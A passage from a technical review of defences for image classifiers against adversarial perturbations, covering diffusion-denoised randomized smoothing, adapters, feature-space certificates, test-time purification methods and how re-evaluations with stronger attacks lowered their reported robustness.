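On ImageNet, using surrogates lowered certified accuracy by only two points, but the test was favourable because the surrogate for the ResNet-50 was a smaller network of the same design, a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, black-box access lowered certified accuracy by 21 points at radius 0.5.

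Salman and colleagues also certified the image classification services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai on 100 ImageNet images. The denoisers improved on plain smoothing for all four services. To save money, they sent only 100 noisy copies of each image, which severely limits the certified radius. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 0.375, even when all 100 copies receive the same label.

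### Diffusion models as denoisers

With the denoisers of 2020, an untouched ImageNet classifier still lagged well behind a network trained on noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, closed most of that gap by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. Its training images have the form

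x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and the timestep t sets the amount of noise. As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0 and the picture fades into noise. The model learns to estimate ε from x_t and t, and this also gives an estimate of x.

Smoothing adds noise without fading the picture, so the defender has to convert between the two formats. Dividing x_t by √ᾱ_t gives x plus Gaussian noise with variance (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t. The right timestep is therefore the one at which

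σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t

The procedure, called diffusion-denoised smoothing, then runs as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the image.
2. Multiply the result by √ᾱ_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate and record the label.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the votes and calculate the radius as before.

The diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues used expect pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0 on the wider one, so the matching timestep has ᾱ_t = 0.5 and step 2 multiplies the image by about 0.71. Halving a radius calculated on the wider scale converts it back to the usual one.

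For ImageNet they combined a public diffusion model of 552 million weights with BEiT-large, a vision transformer of 305 million weights that labels 88.6% of ordinary images correctly. Neither model had been trained for this purpose. They tested 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

| Noise level σ | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
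| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier method of any kind had certified 57% at radius 0.5. Classifiers trained for smoothing still did better at radius 3.0, certifying up to 23.4%.

The strength of the classifier explains much of that 14-point lead. *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists results for a large vision transformer trained on noise the way Cohen and colleagues trained their ResNet-50. The transformer certified 70.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 51.8% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 3.0, which is close to the diffusion pipeline at every radius. The diffusion model's advantage is that it reaches this level with a classifier that was never trained on noisy images.

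However, the denoiser did improve on its predecessors. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues replaced their large pretrained transformer with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, still well above the 41% achieved with the 2020 denoisers. To find out why, they trained seven diffusion models on different sets of noise levels. On images with noise of σ = 0.5, a transformer was 60.1% accurate when the denoiser had been trained only at that level, 68.1% when it had been trained at three levels, and 72.3% when it had been trained on the full range. Training at other noise levels evidently helps, and diffusion models are routinely trained at many levels.

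### Why one step can beat many

A diffusion model normally generates a picture in many small steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, mixes the estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step than on images put through the whole sequence. They argue that the initial noisy image contains all the available information about the original, and that adding fresh noise at each step destroys some of it. The model replaces what is lost with invented detail, which they call hallucination. At σ = 1.0, one step mostly gave a blurry picture of the right object, while the full sequence could give a sharp picture of a different one.

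The blur comes from training with a squared-error loss. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability, so details that differ between these images are averaged out. The full denoising sequence instead draws one of these images at random, including its details, and the classifier may then base its label on a detail that the original never had.

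The fresh noise added during denoising seems to do more harm than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic method, which adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times over 18 steps. For the Wide-ResNet, accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images rose from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5 and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. The transformer gained only 1.5 and 3.2 points, respectively. These gains suggest larger certificates, but the figures measure only ordinary accuracy.

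### DensePure

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, kept the random steps and dealt with the randomness by voting. They proved that, from a noisy image z, an ideal denoising sequence returns a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²))

where p(x) is the density of natural images at x. This is Bayes' rule, and it makes a candidate likely if it resembles common images and lies close to z. A single draw may still land on an unlikely candidate with the wrong label. Over many draws, the most frequent label usually belongs to the region that holds most of the probability.

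For each noisy copy, DensePure runs a ten-step sequence 40 times, classifies the 40 results and takes the majority label. That label counts as one vote in the ordinary smoothing procedure. The theorem still applies because it allows a base classifier that makes random choices.

On ImageNet, DensePure certified 77.8% of images at radius 0.5, 67.0% at 1.0 and 25.8% at 3.0, using the same models as Carlini and colleagues. When Xiao and colleagues ran the one-step method themselves, it certified 74.0%, 59.8% and 19.0%. The gain on CIFAR-10 is harder to judge. At radius 0.25, DensePure certified 76.6%, which is more than the 73.8% that Xiao and colleagues measured for the one-step method but about the same as the 76.7% that Carlini and colleagues reported for it on the full test set. At radius 1.0, DensePure beat both one-step figures by at least five percentage points.

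Without the inner vote, more steps lowered certified accuracy, as the work on one-step denoising would suggest. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also finds that extra steps add variance, and reports that going from one inner vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Voting strengthens whichever label is already ahead, which helps on easy images, where that label is usually right.

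DensePure runs the diffusion model 400 times for every noisy copy instead of once. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and report that ten votes of two steps each still give useful certificates. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) timed DensePure at up to 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image.

### Denoised images differ from training images

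Even a good denoiser returns images that differ slightly from the photographs on which the classifier learned. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write out the difference. If the added noise is σε and the diffusion model estimates it as σε̂, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The classifier therefore receives the original plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised versions differed more from the originals as σ increased, both in pixel values and on a measure of visual similarity. This kind of mismatch between training inputs and later inputs is called covariate shift. It is worst at heavy noise, which the defender needs for large radii. This is consistent with the weak result of diffusion-denoised smoothing at radius 3.0.

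A simple remedy is to fine-tune the classifier by briefly continuing its training on denoised images. When Carlini and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 26.1% to 36.4% for the Wide-ResNet and from 32.1% to 35.5% for the transformer. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise seldom produces the most damaging denoising errors, so they look for those errors with a form of adversarial training that attacks the noise instead of the image. They draw noise at random, change it by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the result.

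| Certified accuracy | Classifier untouched | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, radius 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet, radius 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |

The ImageNet figures come from 100 test images, so each has a standard error of three to five percentage points. Fine-tuning clearly helps, at least on CIFAR-10. Searching for the worst errors gives a further gain at most radii on both benchmarks, but the size of that gain on ImageNet is uncertain.

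Hallucination is also a problem for fine-tuning. If denoising has turned a picture of a dog into one of a cat, training the classifier to call it a dog may do harm. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) therefore separates hallucinated images from faithful ones, counting a denoised image as hallucinated when the classifier mislabels it. The paper acknowledges that a classifier new to denoised images often mislabels faithful ones too at first.

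Lei and colleagues replace the separate denoiser and classifier with a single run of one network. They train the network to produce similar features for the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it with labels. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was on average 5.3 points higher than that of diffusion-denoised smoothing, with 1/85 of the computation at test time. But the method produces a new classifier trained for noise, so an owner who has to keep an existing classifier can't use it.

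### Small trained adapters

An adapter is a small trainable network attached to a large one whose weights stay frozen. Deng and colleagues pass each noisy image through both the frozen feature extractor and the adapter, then add the outputs. A new final layer predicts the label from this sum. They train the adapter and the final layer on labelled noisy images, so the adapter learns to correct the noise's effect on the features. The adapter adds roughly 0.3 million weights to a vision transformer of about 304 million.

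With the larger of two transformers, the adapter certified 75.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 65.1% at 1.0 and 23.9% at 3.0. DensePure is only about two percentage points ahead at each of these radii, and the adapter, unlike DensePure, needs no diffusion model. But the adapter needs access to the classifier's internals, so a customer who uses the classifier through an online service can't apply it.

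It also needs a separate adapter for each noise level. One trained at σ = 0.25 correctly classified 75.8% of noisy ImageNet images at that level but only 0.2% at σ = 1.0. Combining three adapters in one network gave accuracies of 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, somewhat lower than the matching single adapter at each level.

Deng and colleagues report much more striking results on CIFAR-10, where a ViT-B/16 transformer with an adapter certified 92.8% of images at radius 1.0, while no other method in that comparison exceeded 38%. They do not state the image size at which they added the noise. This matters because such a transformer normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, seven times the width and height of a CIFAR-10 picture. Enlarging a picture that much makes any perturbation about seven times as long, so a radius of 1.0 measured after enlargement would be only about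 0.14 on the original. Their ResNet-110 result, 65.1% at radius 1.0, is also more than 20 points above the next best in its table. Neither figure should count as a record until someone reproduces it with the image size stated.

### Certifying features instead of labels

Many systems now use one encoder for several tasks, such as classifying images, finding captions and answering questions. A certificate for one label has to be recomputed for each task. *Feature-Space Smoothing* instead certifies the encoder's output. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

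Let e(x) be the encoder's features, scaled to length 1, and let ē(x) be their average over noisy copies of x. Take the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

S(x) = ½ · (1 + the average of cos(e(x + η), e(x)))

For any x′ at distance d from x, the paper proves that

cos(ē(x′), e(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − d/σ) − 1

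provided that Φ⁻¹(S(x)) is greater than d/σ. The proof applies the slope limit from the previous section to the rescaled similarity. For example, if the average cosine similarity is 0.9, then S is 0.95. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75.

Most encoders are too sensitive to noise for this to help much. The paper therefore adds a denoiser of about 10 million weights before the frozen encoder and a small correcting network after it. Training them requires no labels, only the encoder's features on clean images. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, the two networks increased the average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5, from 0.10 to 0.46.

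Whether a feature certificate protects a label depends on how far the winner leads. If CLIP's best-matching text has similarity a with the image, a rival has similarity b, and the two texts have similarity ρ with each other, the image's label can change only if its features fall to a similarity with their original direction of

√(1 − (a − b)²/(2(1 − ρ)))

or below. With a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and ρ = 0.70, this threshold is 0.998, so even a tiny movement of the features could change the winner. This explains the weak results on caption retrieval. SigLIP 2, an encoder similar to CLIP, ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of images, but at σ = 0.25 only 20.6% had a certificate at radius 0.25.

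Classification results were better because the classes were further apart. On 50 ImageNet classes, with a final layer trained for them, CLIP's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 72.6% using its features and 73.3% using ordinary voting on labels. These figures aren't comparable with the ImageNet results above, because a test on 50 classes is far easier than one on 1,000. So certifying features gives no larger radius, but the same smoothed encoder can serve several tasks.

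The paper also attached smoothed encoders to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Under one strong attack with L-infinity changes of up to 16/255, accuracy on a ten-class test was 84.8% with smoothing and 8.2% without. The smoothing averaged only eight noisy copies to save time. The attack test is the only evidence for this use.

### The best certified accuracies so far

Diffusion denoisers remain a standard choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) builds its base classifiers with them and describes their performance as state of the art. The table gives the highest figures among the denoiser pipelines above. Where a paper reports only its best result over several noise levels, the table shows the σ implied by its radius and clean accuracy.

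| Benchmark and radius | Classifier untouched | Classifier fine-tuned on denoised images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 77.8% (σ = 0.25), Xiao and colleagues | 74% (σ = 0.5), Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 67.0% (σ = 0.5), Xiao and colleagues | 64% (σ = 0.5), Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 42.2% (σ = 1.0), Xiao and colleagues | 40% (σ = 1.0), Hedayatnia and colleagues |
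| ImageNet, 3.0 | 25.8% (σ = 1.0), Xiao and colleagues | 29% (σ = 1.0), Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 76.7% (σ = 0.25), Carlini and colleagues | 79.3% (σ = 0.25), Carlini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 64.6% (σ = 0.25), Xiao and colleagues | 65.5% (σ = 0.25), Carlini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 37.4% (σ = 0.5), Xiao and colleagues | 46.6% (σ = 0.5), Hedayatnia and colleagues |

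Comparing the two columns doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the classifiers differ. On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues used BEiT-large, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used BEiT-v2 base, which has 87 million weights. Both pipelines used the same type of diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, every pipeline used a diffusion model of about 50 million weights. Carlini and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 classifier, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller ResNet-110.

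Among these methods, one from 2022 still has the best results for an unchanged ImageNet classifier. Most later work changes the classifier to reduce computation or achieve a larger radius.

### What "no retraining" means

All of these methods rely on training somewhere.

| Method | Original classifier | What the defender trains |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing | Unchanged | A denoiser for each noise level |
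| Diffusion-denoised smoothing and DensePure | Unchanged | Nothing, if a suitable diffusion model exists |
| Fine-tuning on denoised images | Weights change | The classifier, for a short time |
| Certifying adapters | Feature extractor unchanged, final layer replaced | An adapter and a final layer |
| Feature-space smoothing | Encoder unchanged | A small denoiser and a correcting network |

The title of Carlini and colleagues' paper calls robustness "free" because other people had already done the training. On ImageNet, the diffusion model has nearly twice as many weights as the classifier it protects. One such model can serve many classifiers and any noise level within its range, so the training need not be repeated for each. But the model has to suit the images, and the owner of a classifier for X-rays or circuit boards may not find a ready-made one. They would then have to train their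 own, although this takes only unlabelled images.

Smoothing changes a classifier's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. BEiT-large labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly on its own but 82.8% inside the σ = 0.25 pipeline, so an owner who has validated the original classifier must validate the smoothed version too.

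## Can gradient steps on the input undo an attack?

Smoothing leaves the adversarial perturbation in place and relies on a vote over noisy copies of the image to get the right class anyway. Gradient-based methods try to move the image back, using the same kind of gradient that the attacker used. Some need only two gradient steps per image, which takes far less computation than classifying thousands of noisy copies.

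### Raising confidence in the current label

Most attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct label step by step. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a layer that does the reverse. The layer sits in front of a trained network f and first records the label ŷ that f gives the incoming image x. Starting from γ = 0, it then takes K steps of

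γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ))

and passes x + γ to the network. L is the loss for the label ŷ, so each step makes the network more confident in the label it has already chosen. In most of the experiments K was 2 and α was 0.15. A pixel value could therefore move by up to 0.3, almost ten times as far as the attacker's limit of 8/255.

With the layer, clean accuracy stayed almost unchanged and accuracy under attack rose sharply. The table includes ordinary networks and networks trained with AWP, a form of adversarial training. The NES attack estimates gradients by querying the network for its scores.

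| Network and attack | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, NES with 10,000 queries | 4.8% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training, NES with 10,000 queries | 21.0% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP, AutoAttack | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP, AutoAttack | 29.2% | 39.6% |

### Same regions, same radius

If the network labels an image "cat", the layer makes the network more confident in that label, even if the image is an attacked picture of a dog. The wrapped classifier therefore gives every image the same label as the base classifier, so the robust radius of every input is also unchanged. Croce and colleagues make this argument and conclude that any measured gain must come from hindering the attacker's search. They note one exception, in which numerical error carries an image across a decision boundary, but it is rare and disappears with smaller steps.

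For example, the linear classifier from the first section has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, which gives the point (3, 1) a score of 8 and a robust radius of 1.6. Two steps of the layer add 0.3 to each input value and raise the score by 2.1, to 10.1. If an attacker first moves the point 1.7 straight towards the boundary, the score falls by 8.5, to −0.5, and the label becomes "negative". The layer then records that label and lowers the score further, to −2.6, so the attack still succeeds and the robust radius is still 1.6.

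The layer changes the signal that guides the attack. For a standard loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), the slope at a high score s is about e^(−s), so raising the score from 8 to 10.1 makes the slope about eight times smaller. In a deep network, the layer makes confidence high almost everywhere. The loss becomes so flat that rounding errors can mislead an attack that follows gradients or compares scores, although the adversarial images still exist.

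Croce and colleagues tested this on the AWP network in two ways. They first made adversarial images using the base network alone, which reduced accuracy to 63.7% with or without the layer. They then used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels. With 10,000 queries, it reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the layer, well below the 79.2% that Alfarra and colleagues had reported.

Alfarra and colleagues had already conceded that any perturbation that fools the base network also fools the wrapped one. They regard an attacker who knows about the layer as the least realistic case and argue that tests should cover weaker attackers too. For example, if two networks are equally robust in the worst case, the one that better resists ordinary query attacks is preferable. They also prove that SimBA, a simple score-based attack, needs more queries once the layer is present. However, the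 proof assumes that the layer steps along the direction the attack is currently trying, and RayS doesn't need scores. The layer may well stop someone running a standard score-based tool, which is useful given how little the layer requires, but it doesn't enlarge any robust radius.

### Moving towards every class

A method that enlarges the robust radius of some inputs has to give some images a different label from the base classifier. *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation* (2023) introduced one such method, TETRA, which moves the image towards every class in turn and picks the class that needed the smallest change. Blau, Ganz and colleagues, in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, describe a version called CODIP. For each class i, it starts from T = 0 and repeats

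G = ∇[CE(f(x + T), i) + λ‖T‖²]

T ← T − α · G/‖G‖

where CE is the cross-entropy loss for class i, and the gradient is taken with respect to T. The first term pulls the image towards class i and the second penalises large changes. After 30 steps, CODIP compares the lengths of the changes and returns the class with the shortest. For datasets with many classes, a faster version tries only the classes that the network considers most likely.

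CODIP is based on the idea that an attacked picture of a dog still looks like a dog, so turning it into a convincing dog should take less change than turning it into a convincing cat. This requires a network whose gradients produce recognisable features of the target class. Adversarially trained networks have this property and ordinary ones generally don't, so CODIP supplements adversarial training.

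On the two-class linear classifier, CODIP would never change the prediction if it found the exact minimum for each class, because both classes have the same penalty and the class on the image's own side of the boundary always needs the smaller change. In a network with curved regions, however, an attacked image may lie in a small region with the wrong label, and a confident example of that label may be further away than a confident example of the right one. CODIP can then change the network's prediction, so the argument about unchanged regions does not apply to it.

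### Lowering an energy

Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, use a single quantity for all classes together. Networks compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If f_k(x) is the logit for class k, the energy of the image is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

which is low when at least one logit is high. Their method, ET3, lowers the energy by gradient descent:

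x ← Π(x − α∇E(x))

Here Π pulls the image back to within a chosen L2 distance ε of the image that arrived. Two steps are usually enough.

Each step moves the image along −∇E(x), the average of the logits' gradients weighted by the class probabilities. The leading class has the largest weight, but another class whose logit responds more strongly to changes in the image can still gain more and overtake it.

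Whether this happens depends on details of the logits that don't affect the labels. For example, the linear classifier with score s can use logits of s/2 for "positive" and −s/2 for "negative", or s and 0. Both versions give the same labels and probabilities. In the first, the energy falls as s moves away from zero in either direction, so ET3 only moves a point further into its current class and the boundary stays where it was. In the second, the energy falls whenever s rises, so ET3 always moves the point towards "positive". An attacked point with a score of −0.5 recovers its label after a step of just over 0.1, but a truly negative point with the same score also becomes positive. This moves the boundary, which gives positive inputs a larger radius and negative ones a smaller radius.

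The theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the shift favours the true class. Write r for the true class's logit minus the wrong class's, so r is negative for a mislabelled image. Let p and g be the probability and gradient of the true class's logit, and q and h those of the wrong class's. The theorem assumes that:

- there are only two classes, each with its own logit;
- both logits are exactly linear within distance ε of the image;
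- ε‖g‖ is greater than −2r, so the correct label is within reach;
- p‖g‖ is greater than C·q‖h‖, for some C that exceeds both 1 and e^|r| · ε‖g‖/(ε‖g‖ + 2r).

It concludes that one step of a specified size, no longer than ε, gives the image its true label.

The last condition is hard to meet. When ε‖g‖ is 8, the true class's gradient must be about ten times as long as the wrong class's if the wrong class leads by 1, and about 109 times as long if it leads by 2. The theorem therefore covers images that an attacker has pushed only slightly over the boundary, or cases where the wrong class's logit hardly varies. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so ET3 may also work in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

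Mirza and colleagues also state the theorem for correctly labelled images, but it can fail on those images. One counterexample has a single input value u, logits 1 + u for the true class and 2.5u for the other, and ε = 1. At u = 0 the label is correct, and all the theorem's conditions hold with C = 1.05. The prescribed step moves u to about 0.98, where the logits are 1.98 and 2.46 and the label is wrong. The proof uses an inequality that requires the wrong class to have the larger logit, so the proof is valid only for mislabelled images.

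Even for those images, the theorem is not a certificate. Its conditions depend on the true label, which the defender doesn't know. They also apply only to a given image, and an adaptive attacker can look for another image that doesn't meet them. As evidence that the conditions are realistic, Mirza and colleagues compared the weighted gradients for 1,000 ImageNet images and their attacked versions on an adversarially trained network. ET3 produced the correct label in most cases where the true class had the larger weighted gradient.

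### Why weak attacks flatter these methods

Without a certificate, the evidence for these methods is their accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound on their true robust accuracy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified a common reason why this bound can be far too high. Under many defences, adversarial images still exist, but the defence makes the gradient useless for finding them. Athalye et al. call such gradients obfuscated and distinguish three causes.

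| Cause | How it misleads the attack | General remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with no usable derivative, or numerical errors | The gradient is missing or wrong | Substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| Randomness | One gradient reflects one random draw | Average over many draws |
| Long chains of computation | The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit | Rewrite the problem to avoid the chain |

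Test-time methods often combine several of these features. A method that takes 40 gradient steps is in effect a very deep network, and many methods also add noise.

Test results suggest that gradients are obfuscated if a single-step attack beats one with many steps, if an attacker who knows less about the system does better than one who knows everything, or if random search finds adversarial images that a gradient attack misses. Another sign is an attack that sometimes fails with no limit on the size of the perturbation, since it should always succeed when it can replace the image altogether.

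Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from a 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. One of the other two, standard adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They point out that a single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists.

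### Nine test-time defences, tested again

Four years later, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, including the anti-adversary layer, that run an iterative calculation on each incoming image. Some change the image, and others change the network's internal values. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks limited to 8/255, or 2/255 in the second row. The last column compares each defence's time per image with the base network's.

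| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Base network alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control: corrections to each layer's output | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge defence: a step that raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
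| Self-supervised purification: a search for agreement between altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD: one step guided by a detector of attacked images | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier: several steps guided by such a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal: a search for features typical of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP: added noise, then a learned denoiser | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

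Five of the base networks were already robust, and no defence improved on any of them. Differences of one or two points on about 1,000 images mean little, but AID-purifier lost 5.5 points. Of the four defences that started from fragile networks, only ADP made a large gain, and its 33.7% was still well below what adversarial training achieves.

The original tests overstated robustness for different reasons. For SODEF, the hedge defence and contrastive reversal, the testers made adversarial images on the base network and then gave them to the wrapped one. The standard AutoAttack software returns the original image when an attack fails, so many of the test images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues also tested the wrapped network on the altered images that had failed to fool the base network, because these can still fool the wrapped one. This change alone lowered SODEF's accuracy from 60.9%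 to 52.2%.

The paper on closed-loop control argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradients were too hard to calculate. An attack using approximate gradients cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger search cut it to 5.6%. In the original test of self-supervised purification, a one-step attack often beat attacks with many steps, which is one of the warning signs. Croce and colleagues attacked this defence using gradients from every stage of the purification instead of only the last, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.

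With ATLD, the base network itself had misleading gradients, and many more restarts of the attack exposed its weakness. The AID-purifier paper included an adaptive attack, but it was no more effective than one that ignored the defence, which suggests that the adaptive attack was poorly designed. AID-purifier did help on pictures of house numbers, raising accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%, and ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40%. For ADP, the testers approximated a gradient that they could have calculated exactly.

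Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising, particularly if a defender's extra computation forces the attacker to do even more. Their recommendations amount to a minimum standard for testing. Testers should attack the complete method where possible, average over any randomness, and try both attacks transferred from the base network and attacks that use only predicted labels. They should also run the same attacks on the base network, because a defence that does no better than its base classifier adds computation without improving robustness.

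### Diffusion purification

Purification with a diffusion model seemed to be an exception. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure. It adds noise to the incoming image, as in the one-step method in the previous section, then runs the diffusion model backwards in many small steps to recover a clean image for the classifier. It has no certificate because it doesn't take a vote over noisy copies.

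Nie and colleagues prove two results about the amount of noise. The first is that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as noise increases, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions (a measure of how much they differ) can only fall. This applies to the two distributions as a whole and doesn't guarantee the right label for any one image. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the original clean one. With high probability it is at most

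‖δ‖ + σ·C₁ + κ·C₂

where δ is the adversarial perturbation, σ is the equivalent noise level, κ also grows with the noise, C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C₂ on the diffusion model. This shows the cost of too much noise, but it cannot show that purification removes the perturbation, because the bound is smallest when the defender adds no noise. For a CIFAR-10 image, C₁ is more than 78, so at σ = 0.25 the second term alone is over 19, far longer than the perturbation.

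The evidence that DiffPure worked therefore came from testing it against attacks. Calculating a gradient through all the denoising steps normally takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which calculates it by solving a second equation backwards. They reported accuracy up to 5.4 points above the best adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points above on ImageNet.

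Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method had given misleading gradients. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They approximated the long denoising process with one that had few enough steps to differentiate directly, and used its gradients to attack the full defence. They tested four purification methods on CIFAR-10 using either direct gradients or these approximate ones, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255.

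| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP, another diffusion method | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO, a method without a diffusion model | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The result for ADP almost matches the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found. AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with gradients averaged over the randomness, although AutoAttack is the stronger test for ordinary networks. Under L2 attacks of size 0.5, a much smaller budget, DiffPure kept 79.5%.

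Lee and Kim then proposed their own purification method, which gradually changes the amount of noise it adds over several rounds and does better than DiffPure under their attack. Later attacks have further reduced the measured robustness of diffusion purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) targets the vanishing gradients, memory demands and randomness that defeat standard attacks. Mirza and colleagues list results from another attack, DiffBreak, on ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. DiffPure kept 12.1% accuracy with one classifier and 25.0% with another. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 35.0%, although its clean accuracy was about ten points lower. On these figures, diffusion purification is less robust than adversarial training, which it had appeared to outperform.

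### How well the newer methods have been tested

CODIP has not met the standard that Croce and colleagues set. In the main results, Blau and colleagues attacked only the base classifier, because they considered it "computationally impossible" to attack all of CODIP. Under those attacks, the gains are large. For an ImageNet network trained against L2 attacks of size 3.0, CODIP raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 38.3% to 53.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 66.9% to 63.3%. For the strongest CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 8/255 from 65.9% to 72.0%.

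An attack on the base classifier can stop as soon as the image crosses that classifier's decision boundary. CODIP may easily correct an image just across the boundary, but an attacker who knew about CODIP would push the image further or in another direction.

Other results in the same paper support this suspicion. Blau and colleagues also attacked two of the ImageNet networks with perturbations made on other models, which are not fitted to the base classifier's boundary. Against these attacks, CODIP raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.2 points, recovering between 7% and 17% of the accuracy lost. It recovered 53% and 35% of the loss from direct attacks on the same two networks at the strength used in training. The transferred attacks used an easier set of images, so the comparison is rough. CODIP is also slow, taking about 90 to 133 times as long as the base network on ImageNet even when it tries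 only the 5 to 20 most likely classes.

Mirza and colleagues tested ET3 against attackers who know about it. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, ET3 raised accuracy from 35.4% to 46.2% against an attack that did not account for the defence. For the adaptive test, they followed one of Croce and colleagues' procedures, which combines an approximate attack on the complete method with an attack transferred from the base network. They counted an image as misclassified if either attack succeeded. Accuracy was 37.7%, compared with 35.0% for the base network, so the adaptive attack removed about three quarters of the gain.

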